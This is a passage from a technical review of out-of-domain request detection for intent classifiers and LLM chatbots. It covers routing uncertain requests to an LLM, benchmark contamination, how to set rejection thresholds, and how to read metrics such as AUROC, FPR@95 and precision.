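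If the GPT models' stated confidence were used as an OOD score, a threshold of 0.9 would still let through about a quarter of the cases that had no correct option. The Claude models rarely made such confident mistakes, either because they rejected more of these cases or because they stated lower confidence, and the published figures do not separate the two.

### Sending only uncertain requests to the LLM

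A classifier takes milliseconds and an LLM about a second, so a system can save time by using the classifier for clear cases. Arora and colleagues run SetFit several times on each request with dropout on, which varies the result slightly, and send the request to the LLM if the runs disagree. With ten runs and Claude 3 Haiku as the LLM, the average F1 was 0.696, compared with 0.658 for SetFit alone and 0.736 for the LLM alone. This is about half of the LLM's improvement over SetFit, and the average response took 43% as long as with the LLM alone.

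Zaera and colleagues avoid the repeated runs. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, first predicts an intent. A clustering method trained on in-domain vectors then reconstructs the request's vector, and the reconstruction error is the uncertainty score. If the score exceeds a threshold, Llama 3.1-8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents and either picks one or rejects the request.

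The LLM is fine-tuned without any real OOD requests. Each in-domain training request appears twice, once with the classifier's three candidates and the correct intent as the answer, and once with three randomly chosen wrong intents and "OOD" as the answer. For example, a request about a lost card might appear with "transfer", "balance" and "change address", and the answer would be "OOD". Another paper, *Beyond the Known*, describes UnLLM, which trains an LLM in a similar way on random subsets of the known intents.

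The 70% OOD recall on Zaera and colleagues' company data depends on this fine-tuning. Without it, recall was 40% at about the same precision, and in-domain accuracy was 77% instead of 86%. The random candidates are a weakness because three random intents are usually easy to reject, whereas in live use the LLM is given the three intents closest to the request. Marín addresses this by using the most easily confused wrong options in the training lists half of the time.

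Sending more requests to the LLM did not always help. On the company data, F1 stayed between 0.850 and 0.857 whether the system routed few requests or all of them. On HINT3, it rose from 0.722 with little routing to 0.761 with a lot, then fell to 0.757 with full routing. The routing threshold also limits OOD recall, because the classifier can only output a supported intent. On Curekart, the strictest threshold sent 70% of OOD requests to the LLM, so the system necessarily missed the other 30%. With the most generous of the three thresholds, 96% reached the LLM but the system detected only 74%, so the LLM classified more than a fifth of the OOD requests it received as in-domain.

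A classifier and an LLM also tend to miss different OOD requests. Grote and colleagues took a majority vote among three few-shot classifiers and another among four LLMs. The classifiers caught 38% of OOD requests and the LLMs 42%, but both groups caught only 19%. Rejecting a request whenever either group did so would have caught 61%, but it would also have rejected every in-domain request that either group wrongly rejected. Routing by classifier uncertainty loses part of this benefit because it sends only some requests to the LLM.

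### What the model saw before the prompt

A zero-shot LLM detects OOD requests "without OOD examples" only in the sense that it is given none for the task at hand. Its training text covered much of the web, so it included nearly every topic that users might raise, and perhaps the test requests themselves.

Knowledge of OOD topics from pretraining clearly helps. GPT-4o rejected 83% of held-out CLINC150 requests after seeing only the names of the supported intents, so it must have used such knowledge. RoBERTa and the sentence encoders in earlier sections also learned from large amounts of general text, so GPT-4o differs from them only in degree. This knowledge doesn't make a score misleading, because the model still has it after launch.

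Old test data are weak evidence of how an LLM will handle requests about unforeseen events. For example, HINT3 includes customers' questions about the Covid lockdown, which was new when they sent them. An LLM trained in 2024 has already been trained on a lot of text about lockdowns.

It would be more serious if the model had seen the benchmark in training, because that advantage disappears with real users. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, and its OOD queries are labelled "oos", the same answer that Rodrigues and Vas allowed Claude to give. They did not check whether Claude had memorised any of the dataset. The second app in their swapped-list test was new to RoBERTa but came from the same public dataset, so it may not have been new to Claude. Grote and colleagues say they do not know whether their LLMs were trained on CLINC150, BANKING77 or their third dataset.

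Indirect evidence gives little sign that memorising the benchmarks had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 84.1% on ATIS, a much older public dataset, where RoBERTa reached 95.9%. It often answered with plausible combinations of intents that were not on the official list, which a model that had memorised the labels would be unlikely to do. GPT-4o, given only intent names, detected 81% to 85% of OOD requests in Sali and Toraman's three private datasets, about the same as on CLINC150 and more than on BANKING77. If memorisation had raised its recall much on the public benchmarks, its recall on the private datasets should have been lower, unless those datasets are easier.

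Arora and colleagues replaced intent names with random labels such as "Label-17" so that a model could not simply recall the published name, but a model might still recognise the request itself. A more direct test would be to have people write new requests for the same intents and new OOD requests under CLINC150's original instructions, then compare the model's results on the old and new sets.

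## Setting the threshold and selecting the model

Whatever method produces the OOD score, developers have to choose the threshold above which the system rejects a request. They also choose which saved version of the classifier to use, the softmax temperature, the number of neighbours and the wording of a prompt. They can base each choice on in-domain requests alone or on an OOD validation set. If they use the OOD set, its examples influence the finished system even though no training step used them.

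### Where OOD validation data come in

The table traces these choices in two papers whose models learn from in-domain requests only.

| Paper | Choice | Options | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangal and colleagues | Threshold | Any value | Macro-F1 on validation data with OOD requests |
| Gangal and colleagues | Noise rate of the background model | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | "Works best", data not named |
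| Gangal and colleagues | Saved version of the classifier | All saved versions | F1 on in-domain validation requests |
| Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues | Threshold | Values from 0 to 1 | Development data with OOD requests |
| Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues | Learning rate and length of training | 3 rates, 4 lengths | The same development data |

Some of these choices are easy to overlook. For the local outlier factor, Gangal and colleagues fixed the number of neighbours at 20 but tuned the "contamination rate", the expected share of outliers. In scikit-learn, the library they used, this rate sets the threshold without changing the scores, so they were in effect tuning the threshold. The noise rate does change the scores, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that 0.5 works best for OOD detection without testing it on OOD requests.

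A default setting taken from older work may also have been chosen using OOD data. Gangal and colleagues tried high softmax temperatures because Liang, Li and Srikant had found in 2018 that they help with images. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists the 2018 study among several that tuned their settings on the OOD test images. The effect on a test of voice commands is probably small, since the images were unrelated to the commands.

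Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten models for each of the 12 combinations of learning rate and training length. They picked the best threshold for each combination, then the best combination. Their OOD development requests therefore affected how long they trained the classifier, and so its weights as well as its threshold.

Prompts offer the same opportunity, since a change of wording alone moved OOD recall by up to 21 points in Wang and colleagues' tests.

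### Pooled accuracy or a sum

A team with OOD validation requests has to decide what the threshold should maximise. One option is pooled accuracy, the share of all validation requests that the system handles correctly. If A is in-domain accuracy, R is OOD recall and r is the number of OOD requests divided by the number of in-domain ones, pooled accuracy is

(A + rR) / (1 + r)

Zhang, Hashimoto and others objected to this measure in an earlier paper, *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*. CLINC150's validation set has 3,000 in-domain queries and 100 OOD ones, so r is only 0.033 and recall barely affects the measure. They instead chose the threshold that maximised A + R, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

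Suppose a lenient threshold gives 96% in-domain accuracy and 40% OOD recall, while a strict one gives 93% and 75%. The table compares them on the validation and test sets, assuming the rates are the same on both. The test set has 4,500 in-domain queries and 1,000 OOD queries.

| Threshold | Sum A + R | Pooled accuracy, validation | Pooled accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 136 | 94.2% | 85.8% |
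| Strict | 168 | 92.4% | 89.7% |

On the validation set, the strict threshold gets 90 more in-domain queries wrong and 35 more out-of-domain (OOD) queries right, so pooled accuracy falls, but the sum of in-domain accuracy and OOD recall rises by 32 points. On the test set, where OOD queries are more common, the strict threshold is better on both measures. A team that tuned for pooled accuracy on the validation set would therefore choose the threshold with lower pooled accuracy on the test set.

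Larson and colleagues' BERT classifier had 96.2% in-domain accuracy but only 52.3% out-of-domain recall, and tuning for pooled accuracy probably explains much of that low recall. The RoBERTa classifier in the 2020 nearest-neighbour paper was trained on the same full dataset but tuned for the sum of in-domain accuracy and out-of-domain recall. It had 92.9% in-domain accuracy and 90.2% recall. The encoders also differ, so the tuning rule may not explain the whole 38-point difference in recall.

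The sum has an arbitrary weighting of its own. Let π be the share of OOD requests in live traffic, and suppose that acting on an OOD request costs c times as much as failing on a supported one. The average cost per request is then

πc(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − A)

Maximising A + R minimises this cost only if πc equals 1 − π. With 20% OOD traffic, c must be 4. With 54%, the share in HINT3's Curekart data, c must be about 0.85, so a missed OOD request counts slightly less than a failure on a supported one. Maximising pooled accuracy sets c to 1 and assumes that live traffic has the same OOD share as the validation set. It is better to state π and c and minimise the cost directly. For a banking assistant that asks for confirmation before every transfer, c may be quite low, because the customer can still say no.

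The threshold also has to be set again whenever the model changes. When the number of training examples per intent rose from five to ten, the OOD recall of the 2020 paper's method on CLINC150 fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, while its OOD precision rose from 64.7% to 81.4%. With more examples, the model had become more confident in general, including about OOD queries.

### How far to trust recall on 100 requests

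A recall of 75% measured on 100 independent OOD requests has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 66% to 83%. In-domain accuracy of 93% on 3,000 queries has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so nearly all the noise in the sum A + R comes from the OOD part. Measuring the recall to within three points either way would take about 800 OOD requests.

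Comparing two thresholds for the same model is less noisy, because only requests with scores between the two thresholds are classified differently. The increase from 40% to 75% in the example involves 35 of the 100 requests, which is too many to be due to chance. But if two thresholds differ by only two or three OOD requests, recall gives little reason to choose between them.

Trying many configurations makes the problem worse. If 12 configurations were equally good and their measured recalls had independent errors of 4.3 points, the highest measured recall would be about seven points too high. The actual inflation is smaller because all 12 are tested on the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones. A fresh test set removes this inflation, so the published score should never be the one used to choose the configuration.

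Requests from held-out intents are not independent. The near OOD development set for the single-domain banking test has 400 requests, 80 from each of only five intents. If the outcomes for two requests with the same intent have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 requests give about as much information as 45 independent ones (400 / (1 + 79 × 0.1)).

### Tuning on in-domain requests alone

Without OOD requests, a team can still decide how many supported requests it is willing to reject. For a limit of 5%:

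1. Collect in-domain requests that the model did not train on, and compute their OOD scores.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 199 in-domain validation requests, the threshold is the 190th-lowest score. If later in-domain requests come from the same source, the chance that a given one scores above the threshold is at most 5%, averaged over possible validation samples. This holds for any distribution of scores.

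The 5% limit applies to the average over intents. If lost-card reports make up 5% of the validation requests, the system could reject every one of them and stay within the limit. A bank would want to know that, so it should also compute the rejection rate for each intent.

Unfamiliar wording can cause a system to wrongly reject more in-domain requests after launch. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested image detectors on familiar categories photographed or drawn in unfamiliar styles, which a system should accept. Adding these to the in-domain images lowered AUROC on near OOD images by more than 10% for most detectors on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. Customers' requests are likely to differ in a similar way from those staff wrote before launch.

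Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (*RAINPROOF*, 2022) used this kind of rule for systems that translate or hold conversations. They set the threshold so that at least 80% of the in-domain data pass, reasoning that even carefully made datasets contain outliers. For most assistants, a 20% limit on false rejections would be far too high. They also took the threshold from training data, which is risky for a fine-tuned classifier because it is usually more confident about its training requests than about new ones. The real false rejection rate would then exceed the limit.

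Setting the threshold by quantile leaves OOD recall unknown. To catch 95% of CLINC150's OOD queries, Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector had to reject 6.8% of in-domain queries, while Talur and colleagues' softmax detector had to reject 25.2%. If a team set both thresholds to reject 6.8% of in-domain queries, the detectors would look equally strict on in-domain validation data, however much the team had, but the softmax detector would miss many more OOD queries.

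### Why accuracy on known intents cannot set a threshold

Some researchers try to avoid OOD data by choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on known intents. This cannot work. Take any in-domain validation request and raise the confidence required for acceptance:

- If the classifier had the right intent, the request stays correct or turns into a false rejection.
- If the classifier had the wrong intent, the request stays wrong, because a rejection is also an error for a supported request.

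Raising the required confidence can lower accuracy on known intents but never improve it. With a required confidence of zero, the threshold rejects nothing, so accuracy is always the highest or tied for the highest.

*DROID* describes this procedure, using only in-domain validation data to set the required confidence. It searches from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.02 for the highest accuracy on known intents and reports a result of 0.7. The search could produce 0.7 only if every correctly classified validation request had a confidence of at least 0.7 and ties were resolved in favour of higher thresholds.

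The description of the experiments gives a likelier explanation. In the experiments, the validation set also contains 221 "open-domain" negatives, and the search maximises accuracy at separating known intents from unknown ones. With a quarter of intents known, the set has only 234 in-domain requests on BANKING77 and 760 on CLINC150. Rejecting requests can now raise accuracy, so the search could plausibly return 0.7.

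*DROID* tunes its threshold using open-domain questions about Wikipedia articles. Anyone can download these questions, so a team without real OOD requests could do the same, but the claim that calibration uses "ID-only validation" is still wrong. The classifier was also trained on questions from the same collection, so it should reject them easily, and a threshold that separates them from banking requests may let through an unsupported request for a joint account.

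### Holding out supported intents to tune

Another source of validation data is the training set itself. A team can remove some supported intents, train without them and treat their requests as OOD for tuning. Lane and colleagues' topic-by-topic training of a verifier in 2007 used the same idea. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, developed a more general version for images:

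1. Choose M classes at random, remove them and train a network on the rest. Do this N times with different random choices.
2. For each network, draw S samples, each with equal numbers of images from the remaining and the removed classes.
3. Search for the detector settings φ with the highest average AUROC over all networks and samples.
4. Repeat for several values of M, redraw the samples and keep the M with the highest average.
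5. Use the resulting settings with the original network, which trained on all classes.

Step 3 maximises

(1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j AUROC(φ; network i, sample j)

The averaging matters because a single choice of removed classes may be unusually easy or hard. Mondal and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they trained 50 extra networks.

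They compared this with two easier-to-obtain substitutes for OOD images: random noise, and familiar images with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes that raise the classifier's error. The table shows some of their AUROC results, in percent. VRA and PLF are detectors that reshape the network's internal values before computing a score.

| Detector and number of settings | In-domain and OOD images | Tuned on noise | Tuned on perturbed images | Tuned on removed classes |
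|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF, 7 | CIFAR-100, handwritten digits | 51.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| VRA, 3 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1 | ImageNet, plants and animals | 63.8 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| ASH, 1 | CIFAR-100, handwritten digits | 78.7 | 83.1 | 73.8 |

The same detector can thus be almost useless or quite good depending on what it was tuned on. Even the number of neighbours, which made no difference on CIFAR-10, changed the score by 22 points in one ImageNet test. Mondal and colleagues also tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and found that the false rejection rate at 95% recall varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. A published ranking may therefore partly depend on which validation set the researchers used.

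Removing classes helped most with the detectors that have many settings. For PLF, it gave the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons on the CIFAR datasets and in 12 of 15 on ImageNet and a 200-class subset of it. (Mondal and colleagues write that it did best in all five comparisons for one ImageNet network, but their results show that it did so in three.) For ASH, which has one setting, it did not give the highest AUROC in any of the 15 ImageNet comparisons.

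They conclude that a team can tune this way "without an appreciable performance loss" compared with using given OOD images. That is too generous for PLF on ImageNet, where AUROC fell from 95.3 to 91.9 on far OOD images, though it rose from 76.8 to 78.1 on near OOD images. This makes sense because a removed class comes from the same collection as the remaining ones and resembles near OOD data. The given OOD images also had an advantage because they came from the same source as one of the far test sets.

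The rule for choosing M, the number of classes removed, looks weak. It compares averages from different simulated tests, so a value of M may score best because it makes the simulation easier. The redrawn samples also come from the classes already used for tuning, so they do not show how well the settings work on new classes. On the 200-class subset, the reported results for ASH and PLF match those for the smallest M tried, which gave the worst results of the four values for both. The loss was under one point of average AUROC, so a team could fix M in advance.

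### What carries over to text

Most of this procedure applies directly to intents. The main objection to it is the computation that retraining requires, but this objection is weaker for short requests. Mondal and colleagues needed about half an hour for each experiment, and they warn that the method could require a lot of computation for large language models. In the 2020 nearest-neighbour paper, training a RoBERTa classifier on a few examples of each of 15 intents took 40 seconds, so 50 such runs would take little more than half an hour.

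The evidence comes only from photographs and convolutional networks. Intents differ from photo classes because somebody drew up the bank's list of intents, and requests just outside that list may not resemble those on it. Held-out intents can stand in for a request to open a joint account, but they would poorly represent a customer's complaint about the weather.

The threshold also needs an extra step, because copying it directly from the reduced networks to the full one would be a mistake. Mondal and colleagues never had to transfer a threshold because they tuned for AUROC. Softmax confidence depends on the number of intents. If the top intent has a logit of 4 and all others have 0, the confidence is 0.83 with 12 intents and 0.80 with all 15, although the request fits its intent equally well in both cases.

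A false rejection rate carries over more safely than a threshold. Suppose a team with 15 intents removes three at a time, trains ten classifiers and gets these average results on the removed intents:

| False rejection rate | Simulated OOD recall | Recall minus false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 46 |
| 5% | 66% | 61 |
| 10% | 74% | 64 |
| 15% | 77% | 62 |

If the team weights both errors equally, it chooses a limit of 10%, trains the full classifier, and applies the quantile rule to that classifier's in-domain validation scores. The simulated recall of 74% is a rough estimate for near OOD requests and may be too low for far ones. Every step uses only supported requests, but nobody seems to have tested this combination on dialogue data, so the numbers are tentative.

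### When validation and test requests share intents

An OOD validation set built from held-out intents can look more useful than it will be in practice. In BANKING77-OOS, the same 27 removed intents supply both the development and the test requests, so a threshold tuned to reject questions about how long a card takes to arrive is tested on more questions about that topic. CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS has the same overlap, because Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues split the 100 training requests of each removed intent into 60 for development and 40 for testing.

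Gangal and colleagues' version of SNIPS has the same overlap, while Lin and Xu's has no OOD validation requests. Two papers can therefore both report results on "SNIPS, 75% known" for models tuned under quite different conditions.

The overlap can help more when a team tunes more. A single threshold can capture little about a specific intent such as card delivery. Choosing among 12 training configurations can favour one that happens to separate the removed intents well, and a detector with seven settings can adapt to them even more closely. No one has measured this effect on these datasets, so its contribution to the published scores is unknown.

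*OpenOOD v1.5* rules out such overlap. For the CIFAR datasets, its OOD validation set is 1,000 images from 20 categories absent from the test set. The paper calls tuning on the test data one of the field's "erroneous practices" and warns that it makes results too optimistic. The DNA data that Ren and colleagues released in 2019 was already split this way, with 60 classes of bacteria for OOD validation and 60 different ones for OOD testing, according to documentation from the software company Seldon.

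Validation and test sets with separate categories can still be similar in other ways. The 20 validation categories come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies a near OOD test set for CIFAR, so the two sets share a style and a way of collecting images. For text, the equivalent would be validation and test requests written by the same crowd workers under the same instructions. Sharing workers and instructions is still much better than sharing intents. With BANKING77-OOS, researchers could use 13 of the removed intents for tuning and 14 for testing. SNIPS with five known intents leaves only one intent for tuning and one for testing, so they would have to average results over many draws of the intents.

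### Separate thresholds for near and far requests

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues also tuned separately for near and far OOD requests, which no deployed system can do, because incoming requests aren't labelled as near or far. Separate tuning hides how much in-domain accuracy is lost by tuning for near requests. In their credit-card results for RoBERTa, the system tuned for near requests caught 86.8% of them but had an in-domain accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 81.2% for the system tuned for far requests.

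Neither system achieves both of the better figures, 81.2% in-domain accuracy and 86.8% near OOD recall. If the two differ only in their threshold, the one with 81.2% accuracy must catch fewer near OOD requests than the other. In banking, in-domain accuracy was the same in both tests, which suggests that the same settings were selected both times, so the near and far recalls probably describe a single system.

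### Selecting a model on the test set

The worst case is tuning on the test requests themselves. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen with models that answer questions about photographs. In that paper, "OOD" means that the test questions are of a familiar type but their answers have different frequencies. For example, "no" may be common where "yes" was common in training. The dataset had no official validation set, and most researchers used the test set to choose their models.

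Teney and colleagues trained a standard model with a penalty that discourages guessing the answer from the question alone. The penalty's weight has to be tuned. They held out 8,000 training questions to measure accuracy on familiar data.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on held-out training questions | Accuracy on the OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% |

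Tuning on the test set leads to a weight of 12. Compared with a weight of 5, this scores four points higher on the test set but five points lower on familiar questions, and the loss can't be detected without the held-out questions. Most researchers did check familiar data, but only after retraining the model on a different, more balanced dataset, where the loss was hardly noticeable.

Teney and colleagues tested a baseline that drew answers at random, favoring those that were rarer in the training data. It scored 83% on yes/no test questions, higher than every published method they list, because the test set roughly reverses the training frequencies.

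The threshold in a dialogue system allows an equivalent shortcut. Rejecting more requests never lowers OOD recall, so a model chosen for recall on the OOD test set will tend to reject too much. Teney and colleagues recommend measuring the same trained model, with the same settings, on both familiar and OOD data, and that remedy applies here too.

### For and against OOD validation data

The best argument for using OOD validation data is that most teams can get some. A chatbot that has been running for a few weeks has a log, and if 20% of its traffic is out-of-domain, labelling 500 messages yields about 100 OOD requests. Using these requests to set the threshold changes only one number, so it does not teach the model which topics to reject. Real requests from the system's own users are also the only direct evidence of OOD recall.

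The sample used to tune the threshold has to come from all traffic, not just the log of fallback replies. That log contains only requests that the current detector rejected, so it leaves out the OOD requests that the detector wrongly accepted. A threshold tuned on the log alone would appear to perform very well but leave those errors in place.

One objection to using OOD validation data is that a team has none before launch. The 2020 nearest-neighbour paper concedes that a few-shot setting would not always have a large enough development set, but uses CLINC150's development set to study how the models behave.

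The other objection is that future OOD requests may differ from past ones, as customers' questions about the Covid lockdown did. Mondal and colleagues' results on images suggest that this matters more for detectors with many settings. So a team with a small OOD validation set should use it only to set the threshold.

### A procedure for each data setting

A team with no OOD requests should proceed as follows:

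1. Fix the temperature, number of neighbours and similar settings before looking at any results, or tune them by holding out supported intents.
2. Choose the saved version of the classifier by its performance on in-domain validation requests.
3. Decide on an acceptable false rejection rate, from the simulation or from what users will tolerate, and set the threshold by the quantile rule.
4. Check the rate for every intent separately, and collect more examples for any intent that the system often rejects.
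5. Treat OOD recall as unknown until real requests arrive.

The same steps apply when the only OOD examples are borrowed texts or requests that staff made up. These examples can reveal a broken detector, but the threshold should not be based on them unless somebody has checked that they resemble what users are likely to ask. Recall should be reported separately for examples close to the domain and examples far from it, at the same threshold.

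A team with a live system can do more:

1. Draw a random sample from all traffic, including accepted requests, and label it.
2. Use the earlier weeks for tuning and keep the later weeks for a final test. Put requests about the same unsupported task on the same side of the split, so that the test shows how the system copes with new ones.
3. Estimate the OOD share and agree on the relative cost of the two errors, then choose the threshold with the lowest average cost.
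4. Compute the uncertainty of the recall. With fewer than about 100 OOD requests, stay close to the quantile threshold unless the evidence for moving it is clear.
5. Run the final test once, and set the threshold again after retraining the model, changing the prompt or adding an intent.

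## Choosing the measures and reading them

Once the threshold is fixed, a detector can err by acting on an OOD request or by giving a fallback reply to a supported one. The common measures weigh these two errors very differently, and some depend as much on the test set as on the detector.

### What each error costs

Larson and colleagues chose OOD recall over precision because they consider a needless fallback reply less harmful than treating an OOD request as in-domain. They also reported in-domain accuracy, which is needed to interpret recall because a system that rejects every request has a recall of 100%.

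However, false rejections can also be harmful. Many chatbots pass rejected requests to a human agent, and Qian and colleagues report that businesses judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that it does not hand over. Each needless handover takes up staff time. A customer whose clear request is rejected may also not know how to rephrase it.

The earlier cost formula treated all failures on supported requests alike. To separate them, let F be the false rejection rate and W the share of supported requests that the system accepts but matches to the wrong intent. With π as the OOD share of the traffic and R as OOD recall, the expected cost per request is

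π × c_miss × (1 − R) + (1 − π) × (c_fallback × F + c_wrong × W)

Suppose a stricter threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false rejection rate from 5% to 10%. If 5% of requests are OOD, the change saves 0.0025 × c_miss and costs 0.0475 × c_fallback, so it pays only if a miss costs at least 19 times as much as a needless fallback. If 72% are OOD, as in HINT3's Powerplay11 data, it pays as soon as a miss costs 0.39 times as much. (This ignores W, which falls slightly when the system rejects more.)

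The harm from each kind of error can also differ between intents. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on scam defences, notes that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm triggers a callback before a high-value transfer than when it blocks a routine call. A bank could likewise set a stricter threshold for accepting a request as a transfer than as a balance enquiry.

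Results on Powerplay11 show how a verdict can depend on these numbers. Zaera and colleagues compared their system with a two-step method from the 2024 study by Arora, Jain and Merugu. The older method caught 95.0% of OOD messages but handled only 41.1% of supported ones correctly, while the new system scored 74.8% and 55.7%. Zaera and colleagues say the older method has limited practical use. Yet it fails on 20% of the test messages and theirs fails on 31%, so the older method is better if all errors count equally. With an OOD share of 20%, it would be better only if a missed OOD message counted at least 2.9 times as much as a failure on a supported request.

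A system that rejected every Powerplay11 message would get only 28% wrong, which is better than the new system's 31%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most traffic is OOD. In Arora and colleagues' own tests on HINT3, the best accuracy on each dataset was in the low 70s, about what rejecting everything achieves on Powerplay11. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a system that always gives the same answer. Its best values were between 0.4 and 0.6.

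### The same detector on different traffic

Recall and the false rejection rate are each computed within one group of requests, so they stay the same when the mix changes. Precision combines both groups:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false rejection rate catches 900 of the 1,000 OOD queries in CLINC150's test set and wrongly rejects 225 of the 4,500 in-domain ones, so its precision is 900/1,125, or 0.80. In 1,000 live requests of which 50 are OOD, the same detector catches 45 and wrongly rejects about 47, so its precision is about 0.49.

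| Traffic | OOD share | Precision | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system with few OOD requests | 5% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CLINC150 test set | 18% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Powerplay11 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

To keep a precision of 0.80 with 5% OOD traffic, the detector would need a false rejection rate of 1.2% at the same recall. The effect is stronger when the events are rarer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of legitimate interactions through. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4% of the interactions it stops are attacks.

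That paper advises stating the assumed share next to any precision figure. It also warns that false alarm rates measured on deliberately difficult legitimate cases may overstate the rate in ordinary traffic. A dialogue test made up of unusually phrased supported requests would have the same problem.

A good detector can have low precision if few utterances are OOD. On Zaera and colleagues' company data, only about half of the rejected utterances were OOD. If 5% of all the utterances were OOD, that precision and their recall of 69.8% would imply a false rejection rate of only 3.6%. Their in-domain accuracy of 85.6% means that the false rejection rate was at most 14.4%, so at most about 18% of the utterances were OOD.

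### What AUROC and FPR@95 leave out

AUROC does not depend on the OOD share, but it averages over every possible threshold, including those that reject half of all supported requests. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC and behave very differently at the thresholds a bank would use.

Suppose each detector sorts requests into a high and a low band of OOD scores and orders them at random within each band. Detector A puts 80% of OOD requests and 5% of in-domain requests in the high band. Detector B puts 95% of OOD requests and 20% of in-domain requests there. For A, the probability that a random OOD request is in the high band and a random in-domain request is in the low band is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The two requests share a band with probability 0.23, and half of those pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. B also has an AUROC of 0.875, since 0.95 × 0.8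 is 0.76 and its two requests share a band with the same probability.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| OOD recall at 5% false rejections | 80% | 24% |
| False rejection rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) | 76% | 20% |
| Precision-recall area, 18% OOD | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Precision-recall area, 5% OOD | 0.39 | 0.19 |

B scores much better than A on FPR@95, because A can reach 95% recall only by rejecting most supported requests. But a bank doesn't have to run A at 95% recall, and one that tolerates 5% false rejections should choose A, which catches more than three times as many OOD requests as B within that limit.

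AUROC and recall can also rank methods differently in real results. On the three HINT3 chatbots, Qian and colleagues compared a separate classifier for OOD requests with the highest confidence of an intent classifier. The separate classifier had the higher average AUROC (81.4 against 77.0) but the lower recall at 5% false rejections (21% against 26%). Their own method had a seemingly good AUROC of 82.8 but a recall of only 29%.

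AUROC and FPR@95 also don't measure whether developers can find a good threshold. AUROC uses only the order of the scores. If all in-domain requests score below 0.500 and all OOD requests above 0.501, the AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.49 or 0.51 could misclassify many requests. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) illustrate this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* with imaginary detectors that have equal AUROC but very different score distributions. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of OOD rejection for services built on language models, similarly argues that developers need a calibrated gate, not just an offline score.

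FPR@95 refers to one threshold, but finding it takes labelled OOD requests. Recall at 5% false rejections is more practical, because the team can set its threshold with the quantile rule, using only in-domain requests. The team still needs OOD requests to measure the recall, but not to run the system at that threshold.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied one such threshold to two image detectors, ODIN and SNGP, trained on CIFAR-10. They set it to reject 5% of in-domain images and kept it the same for every OOD set.

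| OOD images | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, recall | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 95.7% | 97.4 | 85.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9 | 88.6% | 99.1 | 95.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9 | 49.1% | 99.1 | 95.1% |

ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9 here but missed half of the house numbers. With the threshold chosen instead on CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, ODIN caught 83% of the house numbers but rejected 19.6% of the in-domain images.

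One new measure averages both error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so better-separated scores give a lower, and better, value. Its proposers acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the result. If every in-domain request scores 0.2 and every OOD request 0.6, the measure is 0.30. Squaring the scores raises it to 0.34, although squaring the threshold too would leave every decision the same. The measure is useful for seeing how sensitive one detector is to its threshold, but less useful for ranking detectors with different kinds of score.

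### One name for two quantities

Gangal and colleagues describe FPR@95 as the share of rejected requests that are in-domain, which is one minus precision. Their published values instead fit the ordinary false rejection rate, the share of in-domain requests that are rejected. This matches the standard definition in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which divides false positives by all negatives. For the detector with 90% recall, the false rejection rate is 5% in all three kinds of traffic, but the share of rejected requests that are in-domain is 51%, 20% and 2%.

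The choice of positive class causes confusion more often. The ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), counts in-domain images as positive, and Qian and colleagues do the same with requests. Subtracting their FPR@95 from 100% therefore gives recall at 5% false rejections, and the HINT3 recalls above come from this subtraction. When in-domain is the positive class, detector A has an FPR@95 of 20% and detector B has one of 76%, the reverse of the values in the table. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention and some that did not state theirs.

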